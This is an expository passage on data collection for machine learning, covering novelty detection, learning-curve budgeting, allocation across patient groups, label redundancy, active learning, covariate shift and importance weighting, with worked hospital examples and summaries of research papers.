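Novel images are much easier to detect when they come from a different collection than the known ones. Abrahao and colleagues used the ten categories of CIFAR-10 as the known classes, and house numbers or pictures from two other collections as the novelties. A simple detector based on the network's highest predicted probability ranked a random novel image as more novel than a random known one about 90% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead treated four of the ten CIFAR-10 categories as new, the same kind of detector reached only 68%. Their own method reached 85% on this task, and Abrahao and colleagues' method reached 99.9% on the easier one.

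Fang and colleagues' method shows a similar drop. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, its F-measure was 0.80 to 0.84 on novelties from other collections and 0.71 when the new classes came from CIFAR-10 itself. The networks and the number of classes differ between these tests, so the gap is only approximate. The networks also date from 2021 or earlier, and current ones may do better at both tasks. But a new disease will usually resemble the known ones more than a house number resembles a dog, so a hospital should give more weight to the harder tests, where the new classes come from the same collection as the known ones.

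### Finding a hidden class with new measurements

None of these methods can separate a new class from a known one if the two look the same in the recorded inputs. In the later version of *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, Zhao, Zhang and Zhou propose a three-part search for the measurement missing at the community health centres whose records list lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia.

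The first model may reject a patient, making no prediction, when its confidence is low. If it has to reject too many patients to reach the required accuracy, and neither more data nor another algorithm helps, the team suspects a hidden class.

In feature exploration, the team has a list of candidate measurements and a budget for taking them. It measures each candidate on a few training examples, trains a rejection model with it, and compares the errors. Splitting the budget evenly wastes measurements on poor candidates, so the preferred version works in rounds. Each round divides its measurements evenly among the remaining candidates, then drops the worse half. With eight candidates and a budget of 240 measurements, an even split gives each candidate 30, while three rounds of 80 give the last two candidates 70 each.

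In a cascade, the first model keeps the cases it classifies with high confidence and passes the rest to a second model, which uses the new measurement. The cases the second model also rejects are the likely members of the hidden class.

The main test used handwritten digits with six alternative sets of features. Three digits formed the hidden class, and their examples carried the labels of known classes. With a budget large enough to measure 30% of all the candidate values, the results depended strongly on the starting features:

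| Starting features | First model alone | With exploration and cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest set | 57.5% | 87.0% |
| Strongest set | 93.4% | 92.5% |

The search picked one of the two best candidates in 90% of the trials when it started from the weakest set, but there was little left to find when it started from the strongest. In a second test, body sensors recorded people walking, running and jogging, and the training data labeled jogging as walking or running. For eight of the nine starting sensors, the search found one of the two best sensors to add.

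These figures are probably optimistic. Zhao and colleagues chose one of the rejection thresholds by its accuracy on the test data, both for their own method and for its rival. They also spread the hidden examples randomly over the known labels, which makes a model unsure about those cases. The method assumes that confident predictions are correct. If doctors recorded every lung cancer as pneumonia, the model could learn to predict pneumonia with confidence, and the rejection step would not flag those patients.

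### Asking people to check confident predictions

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for searching for a model's confident errors by asking a person for true labels. The method requires neither the training data nor access to the model's internals. In the paper's running example, a classifier was trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours. It learned to rely on colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

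The search starts with the deployment inputs that the model confidently assigns to one important class, such as "cat". An algorithm groups them by their features and confidence scores and gives each group a short description. A person first checks one input from every group. The algorithm then repeatedly chooses which group to check next, weighing how often past checks found errors there against how uncertain that rate still is, with higher values of either favoring the group. It lowers its estimate of how many errors a group will yield as the group's unchecked inputs run out.

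This works only if the errors cluster and the available features can distinguish the clusters. Otherwise the search does no better than random checking. In the image experiment, the algorithm checked many images from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs but few of white cats, which the model had seen in training. It outperformed checking at random, checking the least confident predictions, and checking the inputs least similar to the training data. Grouping also concentrated the errors in all four datasets, which included film and product reviews.

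The budget was large, at 20% of the confident predictions, or 2,000 checks for every 10,000. The person checking must also have enough information to determine the correct answer. A radiologist can use a CT scan to correct a confident but wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, which a reviewer could not do from the original record alone.

A targeted search finds errors quickly but distorts how common they appear, so a team can estimate their frequency from a smaller random sample of deployment inputs with carefully checked labels. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given class that makes up 1% of deployment. The singletons in the sample also provide a Good-Turing estimate for deployment, which covers classes that the training source never produces.

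## When more data of the same kind is worth collecting

When a learning curve suggests that more data of the same kind will help, the team has to decide how many examples to buy and how to choose them. Both decisions depend on prices as well as the curve.

### From a curve to a budget

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled records and has fitted the learning curve

error = 0.05 + 0.8·n^(−0.35)

The model's current error is 8.2%, of which 3.2 percentage points can shrink with more data. Twice the data would reduce the error to 7.5%, and ten times the data would reduce it to 6.4%. Halving the 3.2 points would take 2^(1/0.35), or about 7.2, times as much data.

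Suppose also that each new record costs $1 and that each percentage point of error costs the hospital $50,000 over the model's lifetime. Differentiating the curve shows that one more record lowers the error by 0.28·n^(−1.35). At $50,000 a point, an error reduction of x is worth 5,000,000·x dollars. The hospital should stop when the next record brings in only what it costs:

5,000,000 × 0.28·n^(−1.35) = 1

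The solution is n ≈ 35,700.

| Total records | Error | Value of the reduction | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7.5% | $34,300 | $10,000 | $24,300 |
| 35,700 | 7.0% | $57,200 | $25,700 | $31,500 |
| 72,500 | 6.6% | $79,600 | $62,500 | $17,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.4% | $88,100 | $90,000 | −$1,900 |

Collecting ten times as much data loses money, even though every added record lowers the expected error. If the error curve is δ + α·n^(−β), each record costs c, and removing an error of 1 is worth V, the stopping point is n = (αβV/c)^(1/(1+β)) records. In this example, halving the price per record raises the stopping point by 67%. If records cost $2 and a point of error were worth only $20,000, the hospital should stop at 10,800 records, barely more than it has. Fixed costs, such as training annotators, don't change the stopping point, but the purchase is worthwhile only if the gain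 after paying for the records exceeds them.

A poorly determined curve does little harm to this kind of budget. The two curves from the earlier extrapolation example, with floors of 0.08 and 0, fit the same measurements about equally well. At the hospital's original prices, they give stopping points of 54,000 and 79,000 examples. Using the wrong curve loses about $6,000, compared with a net gain of at least $94,000. The loss is small because an extra example near the stopping point is worth about as much as it costs.

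A fixed target is much less forgiving. To reach an error of 10%, the first curve requires 393,000 examples and the second 83,000.

### How far the forecasts miss

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) fitted four formulas, including the power law, to part of the dataset for each of seven image tasks, then used each formula to calculate how much data a given target would require. On ImageNet, their network needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 with an error of 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of images needed for 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

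A formula that predicts accuracy well can still be a poor guide for deciding how much data to collect. When fitted to a tenth of ImageNet, an arctangent curve had the smallest prediction error of the four, but it would have led the team to collect about 4.5 million images for the same target. The other three formulas usually underestimated how many images were needed. With a single round of collection, using the power law yielded as little as 43% of the images required to reach a target. With five rounds, and the curve refitted after each one, the lowest share was 85%.

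Mahmood and colleagues correct the shortfall by aiming above the real target, for example at 70% instead of 67%. To set the margin, they simulated purchases on CIFAR-10, where they had all the data, and chose the smallest margin that reached every target. With this margin and five rounds, the three optimistic formulas led to buying between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum data needed on the other datasets. The margin is risky in a single round. On one driving dataset, it raised the power law's purchase from 58% of the data needed to about 25 times that amount.

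A team that can buy data only once can fit several formulas and treat the lowest and highest estimates as a range. For image classification, this range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. But the range can be very wide. For one detection task, it ran on average from about half to 31 times the true requirement.

*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, adds a price per example and a penalty for missing the target. The method bootstraps the learning curve to estimate a probability distribution for the amount of data required. Suppose images cost $1 each and missing the target costs $1 million. A team with one round left should keep adding images until the next 10,000, which would cost 1% of the penalty, have only a 1% chance of containing the point where the model reaches the target. Compared with buying the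 single estimated amount, the method roughly halved the chance of missing the target, while total costs stayed low.

In medical research, the accuracy of learning-curve extrapolation also varies, according to *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), which reports that earlier work got better results by adding similar external data to the pilot sample. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that, for chest X-rays, the slope of the curve at about 50 examples correlated strongly with the level where performance flattened out. This correlation can help a team choose which task to pursue, but it can't reliably predict how many labels the team will need. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) therefore estimates whether a target is feasible, what it would cost and how much these estimates change if the target changes.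 If a hospital could save $100,000 by accepting an error of 7.2% instead of 7.0%, it would want to know before signing a contract.

### Dividing the budget between groups

A random sample gives each group its share of the population, which is usually not the best use of a fixed budget. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the risk for group g as

σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

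where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n the total. The first term covers what the model can learn only from that group, and the second what it can learn from anyone. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

If a group makes up a share γ of the population, one more example from it lowers the average risk in proportion to γ·σ²·n_g^(−p−1). The best allocation makes this quantity equal for all groups, so each group's share of the data should be proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)). The exponent is less than 1, which raises the share of small groups.

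Suppose that 10% of patients are children, that σ is 1 for both children and adults, and that p is 0.5. For 10,000 records, the first term of the formula gives:

| Allocation | Children's records | Error for children | Error for adults | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 1,000 | 3.16% | 1.05% | 1.26% |
| Best average | 1,877 | 2.31% | 1.11% | 1.23% |
| Equal numbers | 5,000 | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% |

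Moving from population shares to the best allocation lowers the average error by only 3% but the children's error by 27%. Rolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern on five real datasets. The average loss changed little over a wide middle range of allocations, while the losses of individual groups could change considerably. A team can therefore often lower a small group's error with little or no increase in the average error.

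Finding the right allocation from a pilot sample is harder. Rolf and colleagues drew 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, fitted the formula, and used it to choose the allocation with the lowest forecast loss for the worse-off genre. Averaged over ten trials, this allocation gave the worse-off genre a lower loss than population shares or equal numbers did, without raising the average loss. But for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on the pilot. The fitted exponents also differed between groups, while the simple allocation formula assumes they are the same. Collecting the data in rounds limits the damage from a misleading pilot.

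Giving more weight to a scarce group during training is cheaper than collecting more data. In these experiments, it helped most when a group had very few examples, but it helped less than a good allocation of data across groups. It increased the loss on the book reviews.

### More examples or more labels per example

If annotators make mistakes, a team can pay for several labels per example, but it then gets fewer examples for its money. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, prove a bound on the estimation error for a fixed number of labels. With three labels each, there are a third as many examples, which multiplies the bound by √3, but the labels are more reliable. For two classes and equally accurate annotators, their formula gives these bounds, on a scale where one perfect label per example scores 1:

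| Annotator accuracy | One label per example | Three labels per example |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |

Khetan and colleagues conclude that single labels are best when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time.

In their experiments, single labels were best even with much worse annotators. On CIFAR-10, they simulated annotators of whom about a fifth were always right and the rest guessed. Their method, which judges each annotator by how often the labels agree with the model's predictions, had the lowest error with one label per image. A standard method, which judges annotators only by comparing them with one another, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Single labels were also best with real annotations of everyday photographs. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) likewise found that in object detection,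 repeated labels helped only with training methods designed for several annotators, though without such methods they did only marginally worse than single labels.

These results assume that unlabelled examples are free. Suppose instead that each scan costs $50 and each label $5. An example with three labels then costs only 18% more than an example with one, and by the same bound three labels are better even at 90% accuracy.

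A team can also vary the number of labels per image. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that stops labelling an image once the estimated confidence in its label is high enough. In simulations, the same budget covered about 50% more images, or 23% more when the annotators were less reliable.

The choice between cheap, weak labels and expert ones depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned language models on five two-class tasks, with expert labels at $1 and weak labels at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only expert labels worked best above $1,024. The thresholds would differ for other tasks and prices, but a small pilot can make weak labels look like a better choice than they will be at full scale.

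### Choosing examples with active learning

Active learning can reduce the number of labels needed when the model class contains a perfect predictor. Suppose patients have a disease exactly when a blood marker exceeds an unknown cut-off, and the hospital has plenty of unlabelled records. It can label the record in the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the cut-off, and repeat. About 10 labels bring the error to 0.1%, while random sampling needs on the order of 1,000. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows as log(1/ε) with active learning and as 1/ε with random sampling.

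The gain shrinks when no member of the class is perfect. Let η be the best-in-class risk, and let ε now be the estimation error the team will accept. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) cites a lower bound on the number of labels of order d·η²/ε², where d is the VC dimension. Once this term dominates, halving ε takes four times as many labels, whereas halving it in the blood-marker example took only one more label. If η is 5%, reducing ε from 5% to 0.5% raises the bound a hundredfold.

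Active learning still has an advantage in this case. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that, for every model class, the ratio of the leading term in the number of labels to that for random sampling is proportional to η. Ignoring constants, active learning needs about a twentieth as many labels when η is 5%, and about a third as many when η is 33%. The leading term matters most when ε is small, so the saving can differ on a modest labeling budget.

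The number of labels needed also depends on how the algorithm chooses examples. Price and Zhou describe a problem with N candidate predictors in which a few inputs would each rule out half the candidates, while most would rule out only one. The candidates disagree about every input, so a method that samples evenly wherever they disagree needs at least on the order of N/log N labels, while one that picks the most informative inputs needs about log N. With 1,024 candidates, the first method needs roughly 100 labels and the second roughly 10.

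Actively chosen examples no longer follow the training distribution, because the selection method favours unusual or difficult cases. Their average loss therefore tends to overestimate the risk. If the model class doesn't contain the right predictor, training on these examples can also select the wrong member of the class, because which member is best depends on how often each kind of input occurs.

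Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, remove the sampling bias that active learning introduces by weighting the examples. When the labelled set is a small part of the pool, an example twice as likely to be chosen as under random sampling gets a weight of about one half. Every example in the pool must have some chance of selection, so a method that always takes the highest-scoring example has to add some randomness.

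The weights improved linear regression but slightly worsened neural networks trained on images of digits. Farquhar and colleagues explain that overfitting makes the training loss too low, while difficult examples push it up, so the two biases partly cancel. They recommend using the weights for evaluation, where nothing is being fitted. A separate random test set avoids the problem and also lets the team compare active and random learning curves fairly.

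### Signs that the diagnosis was wrong

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. Population registers supplied about 4 million training records, but the best model improved little after about 100,000. It reached an F1 score of 0.59. A transformer and a fine-tuned language model both reached 0.57, so the type of model was probably not the main limit.

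The best model trained on only 987 survey cases did no worse, scoring 0.76, or 0.63 after adjustments for the survey's higher share of births. The survey, unlike the registers, recorded whether people intended to have children. Chance in conception and pregnancy also limits prediction, but Sivak and colleagues estimated that this put the ceiling for the register data at 0.88 to 0.96. The flat curve therefore did not mean that the model was close to that ceiling.

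A team should compare each new result with its forecast, allowing for noise. If the hospital doubles its data and measures an error of 7.9% instead of the predicted 7.5%, the 0.4-point gap could be noise, because the standard error on a test set of 10,000 records is about 0.27 points. Testing the old and new models on the same records gives a more precise estimate of the improvement.

**The average falls but one group's error does not.** Suppose the hospital's error falls from 8.2% to 7.5% as forecast, but the error for children, a tenth of its patients, stays at 20%. The average still falls because the adults' error has dropped from 6.9% to 6.1%. The hospital should plot the children's error against the number of children's records. If the curve is falling, the next purchase should include more children's records. If it is flat, more of these records won't help, and the cause may be poor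 measurements or labels for children. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that extra data from a group sometimes matters a great deal for that group and sometimes hardly at all. It proposes using how well the groups separate in the model's internal representation to predict which will happen.

**The gap closes but the test error stays high.** The hospital can check for this before it buys more data. Its fitted curve implies that 3.2 points of its error are estimation error. For an empirical risk minimiser, the average estimation error is at most the gap between training and test error, so a training error of 7.7%, only half a point below the test error, would be inconsistent with the curve. In that case, unlimited data for the same model class would remove about half a point at most, and the hospital should look at the model class or the inputs instead.

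Smith and colleagues look for the same limit by forecasting bias and variance separately. They repeat cross-validation many times on a small sample to distinguish examples the model always gets wrong from those it gets wrong only with some training sets. Variance usually falls as data are added, while bias stays more stable, so they treat bias plus noise as a floor for the error. Their forecasts correlated strongly with the values measured after training on the full data. But the floor can be too high, because more data can also reduce bias, as in the earlier regression with 100 inputs and 50 examples.

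## What to collect when more of the same does not help

Once a learning curve has flattened above the target, a team can change the model, the inputs or the source of its data. Each change acts on a different part of the error:

- *A richer model class* lowers the approximation error. The team can try one on the data it already has, so this is usually the cheapest option to test. A richer class often needs more examples, so a flat learning curve may start falling again.
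- *New input variables* lower the Bayes risk. The team has to measure them on future cases as well as on training examples, so the cost continues for as long as the model is in use.
- *New sources* reach inputs or classes that the original sampling missed. They lower the mismatch, the error that comes from aiming at the best predictor for the wrong distribution.

Approximation error also affects where to collect data. If the model class does not contain the Bayes predictor, the best predictor in the class for one range of inputs can be very poor for another.

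### A line fitted to a parabola

Suppose y is x², with no noise, and the model class contains only straight lines. With unlimited data spread evenly over [0, 1], training finds the line x − 1/6, whose average squared error on that interval is 1/180, or about 0.0056. On [1, 2], the same line has an average squared error of 241/180, or about 1.34.

The best line on [1, 2] is 3x − 13/6, and its error is much lower, again 1/180. In the earlier formula with two distributions, the approximation error on [1, 2] is therefore 1/180 and the mismatch is 240/180, or about 1.33. Training on data from [1, 2] would remove the mismatch without changing the model class.

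| Model class | Training inputs | Fitted rule | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | [0, 1] | x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| Lines | [1, 2] | 3x − 13/6 | 1.34 | 0.0056 |
| Lines | Half from each | 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Quadratics | Any of these | x² | 0 | 0 |

Extra data can do harm, as the third row shows. If a team uses its model only on [0, 1] and adds an equal amount of data from [1, 2], its error becomes sixteen times larger, even though every new label is correct. The same data does no harm when the model is quadratic.

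### Importance weighting

*Covariate shift* means that the inputs have a different distribution in deployment but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, as in the parabola example. The standard correction, *importance weighting*, multiplies each training example's loss by

w(x) = density of x in deployment ÷ density of x in training

For any fixed predictor, the average weighted loss on the training data then equals the deployment risk in expectation. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with large samples these weights are best if the model class is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is correct. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between the two.

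The intermediate case arises because large weights make the fit depend on a few examples. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training inputs fall in [0, 1] and 100 in [1, 2], while deployment inputs fall in each half equally often. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 in the lower half and 0.5/0.1 = 5 in the upper half. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of examples at (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights), which is 360 here. A compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1:

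| λ | Weights | Deployment error of the line with unlimited data | Effective examples out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.162 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 2.24 | 0.098 | 800 |
| 1 | 0.56 and 5 | 0.089 | 360 |

The middle setting achieves 87% of the possible improvement and keeps most of the effective sample. The best λ depends on the noise, the size of the shift and how wrong the model class is, none of which the team knows exactly. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) therefore averages the fits from several values of λ instead of picking one. The paper proves that, for linear models and large samples, this average does as well as the best possible average of those fits if the class is misspecified, and moves towards the unweighted fit if the class is correct.

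Weighting cannot replace missing data. If all 1,000 inputs fall in [0, 1], there are no examples from [1, 2] to weight more heavily, so the team has to collect some or find a model class that is correct in both regions.

### The cost of the wrong region when the class is right

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the second half of Shimodaira's result. They considered model classes with a fixed number of parameters that contain the true relationship. For large enough samples, they proved that ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee that any method can offer. Its excess risk in deployment is of order

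Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)/n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and deployment inputs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S⁻¹ measures how uncertain the training data leave each parameter, and I_T measures how much deployment predictions depend on it.

The formula shows how much more data a team needs when it collects from the wrong region. For a quadratic fitted to noisy labels, the trace is 3 if training and deployment inputs both come from [1, 2], but 255 if the training inputs come from [0, 1] instead. The team would need about 85 times as many examples from [0, 1] to predict as well on [1, 2] as it would with examples from [1, 2]. If the true relationship were a straight line and the team fitted lines, the factor would be only 7. A richer class can remove the mismatch, but it may need so much data to predict outside the training range that collecting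 a small sample from the right region is less work.

Large neural networks are often flexible enough that the class is nearly correct. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show that flexibility alone does not guarantee this. They prove that even kernel ridge regression, which can fit very flexible curves, has a limit with unlimited data that still depends on the importance weights if the true function lies outside the class. For example, a class of continuous functions does not contain a function with a jump.

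In an experiment by Byrd and Lipton, weighting the training examples changed a deep classifier early in training but had little effect once the network separated them. Under squared loss, this happens because a network that fits every example exactly has zero loss whatever the example weights are. A team with such a network should therefore not rely on weighting to correct a skewed sample.

Another approach is to compute the weights from a learned summary of the inputs. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions and with a large enough sample, this gives a lower expected deployment risk than weighting on the raw inputs, even if the model class is misspecified. The paper assumes that the summary keeps everything in the inputs that is relevant to the label. Differences that don't affect the label, such as a hospital's file format, then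 no longer produce extreme weights.

### Different remedies for different groups

A single model can need different remedies for different groups of people. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the average error of each group a into

error for group a = noise + bias + variance

These are the terms of the earlier bias-variance decomposition, calculated within each group. Under zero-one loss with two classes, variance lowers the error on examples where the models' majority vote is wrong, because a model that disagrees with the vote is right.

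The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these terms, and each difference has its own remedy:

- If the bias differs, the model class suits one group better than the other, and the team should try a more flexible class.
- If the variance differs, the team should collect more examples, especially from the group with the higher variance.
- If the noise differs, the team should measure additional variables. Chen and colleagues prove that no model can then equalise the groups' errors without new information, unless it accepts more bias or variance than the Bayes predictor has.

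Bias can also come from having too few examples, so a team should check whether a group's bias falls with more data before changing the model class.

Two groups can have the same error for different reasons. Suppose one group has a noise of 0.10 and a variance of 0.05, the other has a noise of 0.04 and a variance of 0.11, and neither has any bias. Both have an error of 0.15. Unlimited data would remove the variance and leave errors of 0.10 and 0.04, so the groups would end up with different errors even though both had improved.

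**Income.** Chen and colleagues first predicted whether people in a census dataset of 32,561 records earned more than $50,000 a year. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It wrongly labelled 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men as high earners.

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false alarms. The false-alarm gap is already close to that value, so more of the same data would do little to narrow it.

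A nearest-neighbour estimate put the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Such estimates tend to be too high, and another method gave overlapping ranges for the two groups. A difference in noise is still plausible, because 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned more than $50,000, so it is easier to guess whether a woman earned more than that.

To decide which variable to add, Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups where the model's error rates for women and men differed widely. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in other occupations. They suggest recording managerial jobs in finer categories.

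**Mortality.** The second study used clinical notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which of 25,879 patients would die in hospital. Error rates differed between five self-reported ethnic groups. White patients were the largest group but did not have the lowest error rate. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates even though their death rates were similar (10.3% and 10.9%).

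More training data lowered each group's overall error, but not the error for every kind of patient. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, compared with 5% to 20% among cardiac patients. Adding data did not reliably reduce the error rates for the cancer patients, and Chen and colleagues recommend collecting laboratory results and more detailed histories for them.

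**Book reviews.** The third study predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 reviews, of which 18% were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. More data of the same mix lowered both errors but did not close the gap, and neither did additional text features. The fitted learning curves had floors of 0.0013 and 0.0011, so the researchers attributed the gap to bias and variance, not noise. Floors this low would mean that review text predicts ratings almost perfectly, which is hard to believe, and Chen and colleagues note that such floors are difficult to estimate.

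They then kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the reviews of women's books from a tenth of that number to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. But the balanced training set had about as many reviews of women's books as the full one, so the improvement over the full data must come from either the smaller number of men's reviews or the switch from a random forest to linear regression. If the smaller number of men's reviews caused it, this case is like the third row of the parabola table, in which data from one group pull the model away from the best fit for another.

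### When another source hurts

A new source is useful only if it provides information about the cases the model will face. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives a formula for this usefulness when an unknown factor affects the label. The value of an observation is the information it gives about the factor, minus the information it would still give about the factor if the team already knew the label it wants to predict. An observation can therefore reveal a great deal about a clinic but have no value for diagnosing its patients.

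In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) measured the effect of pooling using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. Their models used each patient's first 24 hours of data to predict death, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients per hospital. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

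Adding one hospital's records to another's could help or hurt. Data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Outside data sometimes worked better than a hospital's own. At hospital 73, a model trained only on data from hospital 199 beat one trained on hospital 73's own records by 0.06. This is probably because only 1.9% of hospital 73's patients died, which left roughly 28 deaths in its 1,500 training records.

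Shen and colleagues wanted to choose sources without training a full model on each. Their best method trains a simple classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart, then averages the predicted probability that each of the candidate hospital's records came from that hospital. This score is about 0.5 if the hospitals look alike and close to 1 if they are easy to distinguish. It somewhat predicted how well a model would transfer (correlation −0.30), while differences in patients' age, race and sex did not reliably predict this.

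| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died. The ordering was similar with two other kinds of model, though a neural network for time series improved slightly at hospital 443 even with added data from the three least similar hospitals. This gain is consistent with the parabola example, in which a more flexible class could fit data from both regions.

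A model can also improve on average while getting worse for a subgroup. At hospital 199, adding data from the three similar hospitals lowered accuracy for the worst-off group from 75% to 50%, while at hospital 443 it raised it from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples, but a hospital should still check each group separately before accepting a pooled model.

### Variety against volume

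If a model has to work in places it has never seen, adding a new place to its training data may help more than adding many examples from a familiar one. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested this with robots that learned tasks such as pouring water by copying human demonstrations. The study used over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

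The main experiment used up to 120 demonstrations from each of 32 environments, with a different object in each, and the robots' test took place in eight new environments with new objects. Performance kept improving with more environments, but it levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment, which is 400, 800 and 1,600 in total for 8, 16 and 32 environments.

A rough model explains the pattern. Suppose the error from limited data is A/M + B/(M·K), where M is the number of environments and K is the number of demonstrations in each. A reflects how much environments differ, and B reflects how much demonstrations differ within an environment. If A is 1 and B is 10, then 16 environments with 100 demonstrations each give an error of 0.069. Doubling the demonstrations in those environments lowers the error to 0.066, while spreading the original 1,600 demonstrations over 32 environments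 lowers it to 0.038.

The learning curve therefore depends on whether the team counts demonstrations or rooms. Error levels off as the team adds demonstrations from the same rooms, but it is still falling as the team adds new rooms. A random split into training and test data would hide this difference, because the test set would contain the same rooms as the training set. To see it, the team has to hold out whole rooms, or whole hospitals in the medical case.

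The researchers recommend covering as many environments as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. Using several objects per environment helped when there were few environments but made almost no difference when there were 16. They applied this approach to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new environments. Harder tasks may need more demonstrations per environment.

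They also estimated that it would take 1,191 environments to score 0.99 out of 1 on moving a computer mouse onto its pad. This forecast is unreliable because it extrapolates from six points and assumes that the error would keep falling toward zero as environments are added.

Good performance required a suitable model as well as varied data. On the same data, replacing a small vision network with a medium one and then a large one raised the score for pouring water from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. Enlarging the part of the model that generates movements brought no improvement. A team that had tested only the small vision network might have collected data in more rooms when it needed a larger vision network.

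### Capacity and the data mixture

Limited capacity can keep a model from learning anything from a dataset. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They checked how many of these facts the models could complete.

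A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text, and began to improve steadily only when they made up more than 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% or less of the text, and reached 80% accuracy when their share was 40%. Longer training didn't help much. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the smaller model had learned almost none of them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

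Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a problem of allocating limited storage. If a fact accounts for a fraction f of all predictions, each bit the model stores about it lowers the average loss by f bits. Suppose f is one in a million for each fact in a set, and a model of a given size could lower the loss by two millionths of a bit by using one more bit for web text. The best model of that size then stores none of these facts. A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text, so another bit used there lowers the loss by less. Once that reduction falls below one millionth of a bit, all the facts with this frequency become worth storing at about the same model size.

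This is approximation error, because the best model of that size does not store the facts even with unlimited data. As with the parabola, the best predictor depends on the mixture of data.

The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. The measured exponent was 1.15, against a predicted 1.28, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. A specialised dataset can therefore look worthless in a pilot with a small model when the full-size model would learn from it.

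If a larger model is too expensive, the team can make each fact more frequent without giving the specialised data a larger share of the text:

- *Using fewer facts.* The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from all 1.28 million biographies at shares that preserved its general abilities. Trained on a random half of them, it answered 37% of questions about the full set correctly. With 62.5% of the biographies, its accuracy fell back to near zero.
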